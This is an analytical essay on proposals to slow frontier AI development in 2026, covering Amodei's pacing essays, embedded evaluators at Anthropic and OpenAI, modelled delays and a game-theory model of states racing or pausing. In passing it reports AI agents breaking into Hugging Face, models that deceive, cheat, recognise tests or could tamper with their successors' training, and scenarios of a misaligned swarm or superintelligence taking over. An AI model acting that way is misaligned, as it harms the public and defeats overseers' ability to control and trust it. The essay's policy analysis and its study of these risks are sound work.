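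The request was modest, which helps explain why so many people signed but also makes their signatures harder to interpret. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and must slow it down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows coordination may be needed and knows that the others know it too. A worried engineer could now see that a thousand colleagues, some of them very senior, had publicly expressed the same worry.

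One reply was that China would not wait. That is a stronger argument against slowing down than against building the tools, because Americans would need the tools to find out whether China was waiting.

Another reply was that the companies could just stop. The signatories had anticipated this, saying that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone because its rivals would carry on. Companies that tried to stop together might face legal problems. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law. Still, a company could stop alone despite the pressure, and Anthropic showed four months later that it could at least delay something.

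Critics also suspected self-interest, because established companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a newcomer out of business. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", and one of his own arguments lends support to the accusation. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leaders. But he also wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance with it to shield companies from liability. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

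### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones in that incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

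His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

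Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. The order makes some sense, because rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to go slowly if nobody outside the company can see its training runs.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

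### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
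- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- The 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help to improve later ones would become compulsory.
- The government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because the benefits are large. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland objects that the essay relies too heavily on a slowdown inside the United States, given how short he thinks the American lead is.

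Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take without a law. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports him saying that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought readers were overlooking another sacrifice, the transfer of a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

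After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before applying it to research aimed at making future models more capable. This rule, which Amodei calls an experiment, is a short version of the legal waiting period. The company can still use the new model for safety research during those two weeks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses some of the worst dangers, which come while a company is using a model internally, perhaps long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover everything and how staff respond to an alarm, which nobody can learn by testing the model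 alone. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

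Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which presented the first results on 5 November, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that evidence had been redacted, and tabulate which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about the redacted evidence.

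METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one discrepancy. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The discrepancy is small, but outsiders could not have found it from the public report.

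METR had published an earlier review in October under terms that seem less favorable to openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. However, they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw far more information that Anthropic had reason to hide. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is.

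OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors, each with its own task:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
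- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.
- Staff of the research group Transluce will spend six weeks on site, checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and the gaming of scores (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

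NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he welcomes the pilot and thinks the four assessors were well chosen. He points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and instead presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a weaker commitment in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. He hopes the pilot is a step towards keeping Altman's pledge rather than a retreat from it.

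OpenAI may ask Apollo to delay publication or to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the evaluators establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells an evaluator that staff switched off a monitor during a training run, the evaluators might confirm this from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also means that an employee who wants the public to know something should tell the evaluator where to find the proof.

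None of these evaluators has the job of stopping a training run. Before the Hugging Face attack, a monitor raised the alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. An embedded evaluator could have objected and later told the public, which might have changed the decision, but the decision would still have been the company's.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Staff and existing models keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the run can use whatever they find when it starts in January. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues used, six weeks of research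 makes the same run about 13% more effective. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect, despite sounding shorter, provided that companies apply it to every new model, because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same project's model up to the arrival of superintelligence, a later end point than Lifland's.

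| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

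A 60-day wait after each of six generations of models would total 360 days, but the modelled delay is about a third of that, because during each wait researchers use the best model already available, which is only slightly behind. All the estimates depend on one group's model of how fast AI would improve itself, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But they would have to be too low by a factor of three or more for a 60-day wait to gain even the lower end of Amodei's "year or two".

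Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85, and he advises stopping the car instead.

Amodei defends the six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His argument is about what Anthropic gives up, whereas the two to three days measure what the world gains. But if the company's research falls only days behind, it has sacrificed less than six weeks of its position. It may still lose revenue by selling the model later, which matters to a company that had just raised $81 billion on the stock market (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training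 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

The better case for these measures is that others may copy them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Even Lifland sees value in rehearsing a waiting period before anyone needs a long one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more critical of the whole strategy. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, which spurs its rivals to go faster, and he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate.

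### Where the other companies stand

Embedded evaluators are the best test of Amodei's theory so far. The example spread quickly, but in a weaker form. Altman made his pledge on the day the September essay appeared, and two months later OpenAI had outsiders under contract.

By that same evening, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also publicly agreed with Amodei, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella joined them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the others use to train their models, had dissented two days earlier. Parekh describes the companies as proposing to slow themselves while asking the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. A chief executive can agree to that and change nothing until the government acts, so Musk's and Hassabis's agreement is weaker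 evidence of commitment than a delayed training run would be.

Meta fits the pattern least well. Zuckerberg disputes the danger, yet he wants companies to spend most of their computing power on customers, and Meta held back its Muse model for months. That is longer than Anthropic's delay, though companies also hold back products for commercial reasons. Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further than Zuckerberg by signing the July statement. He wrote that AI is progressing at a rate society might not be ready for and will lead to "unprecedented social and safety risks".

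### What employees can do besides signing

Scher and colleagues estimate that so few researchers can advance frontier models that a company would notice if even a few hundred of them refused a particular kind of work. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within the week. This showed that staff can have such power, though they did not use it to slow AI development.

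Employees can refuse specific work without going on strike. An engineer might decline to help a new model improve its successor until the company has met its own security standard, while continuing their other work. This works best when colleagues also refuse, since a manager can easily reassign one person's task. Refusing will also become less effective as models take over more of the research and the company needs its researchers less, which is about when researchers would most want to refuse.

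Resigning is a clearer signal, but it takes a worried person out of the decision and may leave it to someone less worried. People who resign can speak more freely, within the limits of confidentiality agreements and whistleblower law. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers publicly called the conditions for the company's embedded evaluators unacceptable, which would be awkward for a current employee to say.

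Employees who stay at AI companies can press for particular measures. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the US government gets involved, and employees could do some of that design work. They can also endorse legislation, as some did with the Sanders–Casar bill. Those employees told lawmakers much more about what they want than they could have with a request for tools, and they openly disagreed with any employer who, like Amodei, rejects a pause.

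## Would a slowdown reduce the danger, and could it hold?

Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait after every new model would delay superintelligence by only about four months. People who want a longer slowdown have to show that the extra time would lower the risk and that rivals would keep to the agreement. A pause would achieve little unless researchers learned how to control superintelligence before the agreement expired or collapsed.

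### What the time would be for

We can roughly estimate how long some of the work would take. Christiano thinks companies may need six to twelve months to secure themselves against theft. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, and the equipment for checking compliance with a treaty might take one to two years to prepare. A slowdown of about two years would allow time for all three if the work began at once.

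After the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman spoke of needing "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Programmers need time to fix such flaws before attackers get a model that can find them too.

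Amodei also wants time for public deliberation, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use the technology. Neither deliberation nor alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) has an obvious end point, and estimates of the time needed differ most for alignment.

### One or two years, or many

Amodei argues for an extra year or two because researchers can learn so much from today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In his November essay, he writes that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and on his view every month of careful work lowers the risk.

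Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even after accounting for what he calls the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. He and Amodei differ partly in their standards. Cutting a 20% risk to 5% would be a great reduction, but it would leave Lifland far from high confidence. They also disagree about what it would take to make the risks "very small". Amodei believes the right choices can do it, while Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown.

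How much a slowdown would help depends largely on whether lessons from today's models will hold for far more capable ones. Researchers can catch a present-day model lying because they can still check its work, but a superintelligence might hide its aims too well for people to find them. If the lessons carry over, a year or two of experiments would help a great deal; if not, researchers will have to repeat much of the work at each new level of capability. Nobody can settle this by experiment yet because the more capable models don't exist.

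The AI Futures Project has a second reason for wanting development to take many years. Even if a company aligned its AI perfectly, its leaders would for some months control "the world's only army of superintelligences", and some of the options this gave them would amount to taking over the world. Preventing that would require other companies and countries to catch up, which is one reason Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

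The timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its length. Amodei's reasoning suggests stopping late, when models are most like the dangerous ones. But developers would then have to recognise the last safe moment and act on it, and in June OpenAI's staff continued their test despite an alarm.

### The benefits that a delay would put off

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a blunter version of the same worry, that a delay hardly matters for later generations but people alive today might die just before very long lives become possible.

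A rough calculation shows how many more people might die because of a delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about four points.

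Someone who thinks the danger is near Christiano's estimates will find those figures easy to reach, although an AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. On these assumptions, someone who puts the entire risk of extinction below 0.4% should oppose even a one-year delay. The medical argument is therefore strong only for people who already think that the danger is small or that extra time would do little to reduce it.

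A slowdown need not take away the AI that people already have. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes restrictions that would let everyone keep using existing models, partly to make restraint easier to accept. Patients would lose only the benefits that more capable models could have added. They would lose even less under pacing, where Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast".

### Would progress catch up all at once?

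If companies stopped training new models while factories went on making chips and researchers went on improving methods, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in capability. If the stock of chips doubled each year and better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the first big training run after a two-year pause could be 36 times as effective as the last one before it (four times the chips, used nine times as efficiently). Safety researchers would have had no chance to study models of intermediate capability.

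After the jump, AI would normally be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause. It might be less advanced, because researchers learn a lot from large training runs and would have gone two years without any. Still, a jump is harder to manage than steady progress. A slowdown can avoid one by also limiting research, as Scher and colleagues propose, or by raising the ceiling on capabilities in small steps, as in Plan A.

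Both remedies work only while the agreement holds, so this objection is strongest against a pause that covers only training and against any agreement likely to fail.

### Careful developers and careless ones

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports a global pause but does not want careful companies to stop alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that they must. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants the careful companies to stay ahead and then pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless rival allows. A joint lead of two months, for example, would give them two months for alignment research on models at the brink of superintelligence. They would release their superintelligence just before the rival caught up. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a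 better one for a world that cannot agree to stop.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is functionally the same as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases the developers decide they are the good guys and speed up so the bad guys don't get there first. The AI Futures Project questions whether the plan would work, because it does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks people who go on building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason, though he adds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it may seem.

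Irving (2026) gives a more practical answer in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company could announce that it was stopping frontier training, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move its researchers to alignment and products. It would invite others to join and resume training if they didn't. This greatly weakens Alexander's objection, because a company with a three-month lead that paused for one month would still be about two months ahead. Irving also argues that getting companies to promise to pause if others do is not necessarily easier, since each would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. But a company deciding whether to end a unilateral pause would face the same ambiguity.

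Amodei's position has some of the same tension as Alexander's. He insists that his "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that nobody can affect when. Only the second claim would make a slowdown pointless. *AI 2040* accepts the first and still recommends waiting until 2040. Grace notes that people tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

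She also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people think. Countries have held back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, over safety or ethics, and other technologies have stalled without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930.

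AI is harder to slow now than when Grace was writing in December 2022. Unlike penicillin in 1928, it has investors with a lot of money at stake. Axios calls AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

Her best argument still holds despite the boom, because it concerns what the builders themselves stand to lose. If a technology would ruin whoever made it, people would have no economic incentive to make it and would do so only by mistake. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people can see that it would do them no good. If the people able to build superintelligence saw it the same way, restraint would be easy. Many of them don't, and some who do fear it are building it anyway.

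### Why rivals race when all would rather slow down

Suppose two companies each think AI would be safer if both slowed down. Each still does better by racing, because it wins the market if the other slows and avoids being left behind if the other races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains how Altman can tell reporters that pacing is "in everyone's interest" while OpenAI keeps competing.

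The trap is worse for companies because a company keeps the profits from winning but shares any catastrophe with everyone else, so it has less reason to be careful than the world as a whole. Its leaders may also believe that a rival would use the power worse. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and carry on partly because each sees himself as the lesser evil.

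Governments face a similar problem, but it is a prisoner's dilemma only if each government would rather race than pause when its rival has paused. A state that feared losing control of AI enough would prefer to pause too.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how much fear it would take. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, so they have a side in the debate.) In their model, two states each choose once, to race or to pause. Five quantities decide what is best for each:

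- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leading state's advantage. At zero the two are level.
- Uncertainty, σ, makes it easier for the state that is behind to win anyway.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely. At 0, it does as well as the winner.
- Safety, *s*, is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it has built. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.
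- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states suffer it, whichever of them caused it.

If both states follow the same policy, the leader's odds of winning are e^(Δ/σ) to 1. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same policy. A state then does best to join a pause that its rival is keeping if

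*C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − e^−*B*) / (1 − *s*) − 1

and to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ *s* × *W* × *q* × (e^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Take two evenly matched states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its odds rise from even to about 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance. But winning is now worth only 0.85 − 0.15*C*, because of the risk. Working out all four combinations for three values of *C* gives these payoffs to one of the states:

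| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. Each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). So both race and get 0.28, when they could each have had 0.50 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it falls within what Roussel and colleagues call the world of Preemption.

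At *C* = 3, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses but to race if its rival races. Both states could keep pausing or both could keep racing, depending on whether they trust each other. Verification would help most here, because each state wants to keep the agreement as long as it can see that the other is keeping it.

Joining a pause becomes worthwhile for a state at *C* ≈ 1.6, and pausing alone becomes worthwhile at *C* ≈ 8.9. At *C* = 10, each state therefore pauses without a treaty, even if the other races, though pausing is only slightly better than racing.

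A lead changes the model's result. If *C* stays at 3 but one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does. The trailing state prefers to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. So if Trump is right that the United States leads China "by a lot", the harder task in this model is to persuade China to pause.

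### What the result rests on

The model assumes that a slowdown reduces the danger. In it, a state that pauses has no risk of losing control, and if both states pause, one of them still eventually gets a safe superintelligence. Suppose instead that pausing only cuts the risk from 15% to 10% and slows a state down just as much. For evenly matched states, joining a pause would then be worthwhile only if *C* were at least about 6, instead of 1.6, and pausing alone only if *C* were at least about 29. Someone who doubts that extra time would help much with alignment should also doubt that states will find a pause to be in their interest.

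The value of winning matters too. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" amounts to setting *W* at 1. If the loser would still enjoy some of the benefits, so that *W* is 0.7, a state should join a pause once *C* reaches about 0.8. More uncertainty about who would win (σ) also makes pausing more attractive. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its formulas one of the two states always does.

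The paper lists other simplifications. Real states make many moves and can react to each other, and they contain parties and companies with their own interests. More than two countries may eventually be able to race, which, according to the paper, would probably make pausing less attractive. The 15% is also a rough choice, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

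Leaders choose according to the cost they perceive, which may differ from the true cost. The authors think this perceived cost is rising, and they point to the warnings of 2023, the international declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. These show that governments took an interest, but a government can open an institute while valuing *C* at well below 1.6. The authors themselves say there seems to be only limited room for a moratorium at present. The model is most useful for showing that the race is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that the United States or China is close to stopping.

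### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

If leaders do come to fear superintelligence enough, they may find that they can no longer stop it. Barnett, who works at the institute that drafted the treaty to halt development, describes several ways this could happen. They fall into four groups, concerning chips, training limits, dangerous models and politics. He also judges how hard the developments in each would be to reverse:

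| Development | Why it makes restraint harder | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many owners and countries | Inspectors cannot find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small sites | Each site stays under the limit | With difficulty |
| Training methods improve | Dangerous models need less computation | Almost impossible |
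| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Copies can run on a few chips | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and businesses resist limits | With difficulty |
| States refuse inspections | No country can trust the others to comply | Yes |

Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold each year. If a dangerous model needs a thousand times more computation than a treaty allows, better methods would close that gap in a little over six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast rate.

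A slowdown would abruptly become harder to enforce once someone had trained a dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted such a model might still be unable to prove to a rival that no copy was left. Inspectors would then have to watch how people used even small groups of chips, which is far harder than stopping someone from training the model.

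Nobody knows where the points of no return are, and a government might recognise one only after passing it. Barnett therefore recommends five preparations: tracking existing chips, keeping chip-making concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, following what AI can do at home and abroad, and building trust with China by exchanging information. None of these would halt AI, and he thinks they would be a relatively small burden today. That is broadly true for governments, but smaller companies might disagree, because he would have them rent computing power from large providers instead of buying their own chips.

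Political willingness could move in the opposite direction. Barnett doubts that leaders would accept intrusive inspections today but thinks they might if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Incidents like the one in July make that change of mind more likely. Governments could then become willing to act just as they lose the practical means to do so. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, similarly argues for laying the groundwork early, because without it countries may be unable to coordinate at all or may have to use "much worse mechanisms".

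According to Axios, in June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, though Amodei opposes an actual pause. Some preparations for a pause depend heavily on timing. Barnett wants the next generation of AI chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report the chips' location, and wants the chips to stop working if the devices can't report it. If governments require this only after that generation has gone on sale, they will need another way to locate those chips.

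## How can leaders be held to account for what they say about the danger?

Leaders are more likely to restrain AI if they think that losing control of it would do great harm. Nobody else can see what they think, so voters, investors and courts have to go by what they say and do. Some leaders have been remarkably frank about the danger. That makes them easier to hold to account, which gives them a reason to say less next time.

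### What leaders have said

Leaders talk about superintelligence in three main ways, and the same person may use all three. They admit a grave risk and carry on, play the risk down, or urge their own side to build it first.

Amodei is the best-known example of someone who admits the risk and keeps building AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His original claim was broader and covered some catastrophes that would leave most people alive. On Logan Bartlett's podcast in October 2023, he gave that range for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation, whether through failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, or conflict between them.

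Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger added that current models pose little risk and that he was worried about superintelligence.

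Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He helped found OpenAI that December. Politicians have made similar admissions. In a speech on 26 October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely and extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He also said his government would not rush to regulate.

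Leaders can play the danger down without denying it. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's remarks on the podcast *Relentless*, released on 25 July 2026, are a more complicated case. "We’re now, like, in the singularity," he said, and he expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, unleashing progress that may be hard to control. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman also described some other companies' visions of the future as "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them.

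Altman had announced such a moment before. In June 2025 he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025). Academics disputed his 2026 claim. *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026) reports their view that AI cannot yet make itself smarter. An expert cited in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the Hugging Face breach didn't prove Altman's claim. The quoted remarks contain no false statement about the danger, because Altman gave no estimate of it. By September he was calling for a slower pace.

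Vance also called for a race in his Paris speech, where he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Trump's "whoever wins superintelligence wins" is the plainest American example. Vladimir Putin had told Russian students on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Companies also make this argument. After the White House accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that line among critics' charges against the company.

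Leaders who admit that superintelligence poses a grave risk owe the public a justification for continuing to pursue it. Those who play down the risk should show their evidence, and those who call for a race to superintelligence should say what would persuade them to stop.

### Is it wrong to impose such a risk on everyone?

Everyone imposes some risk on others. A driver might kill a pedestrian, but the chance on any one trip is tiny, the pedestrian benefits from a world with cars, and the victim's family can claim compensation. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

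Superintelligence might benefit nearly everyone if it cured most diseases. Its development is harder to call fair, because people can't opt out of the risk, the companies' owners would receive an outsized share of the profits, and nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction.

The size of the risk also matters. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a limit on the risk of death that an industry may impose on a member of the public in the wider interest of society: 1 in 10,000 per year. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times that limit, and the risk is of everyone dying at once. Amodei's 25% can't be compared this way because he gave no time period and was not talking only about deaths.

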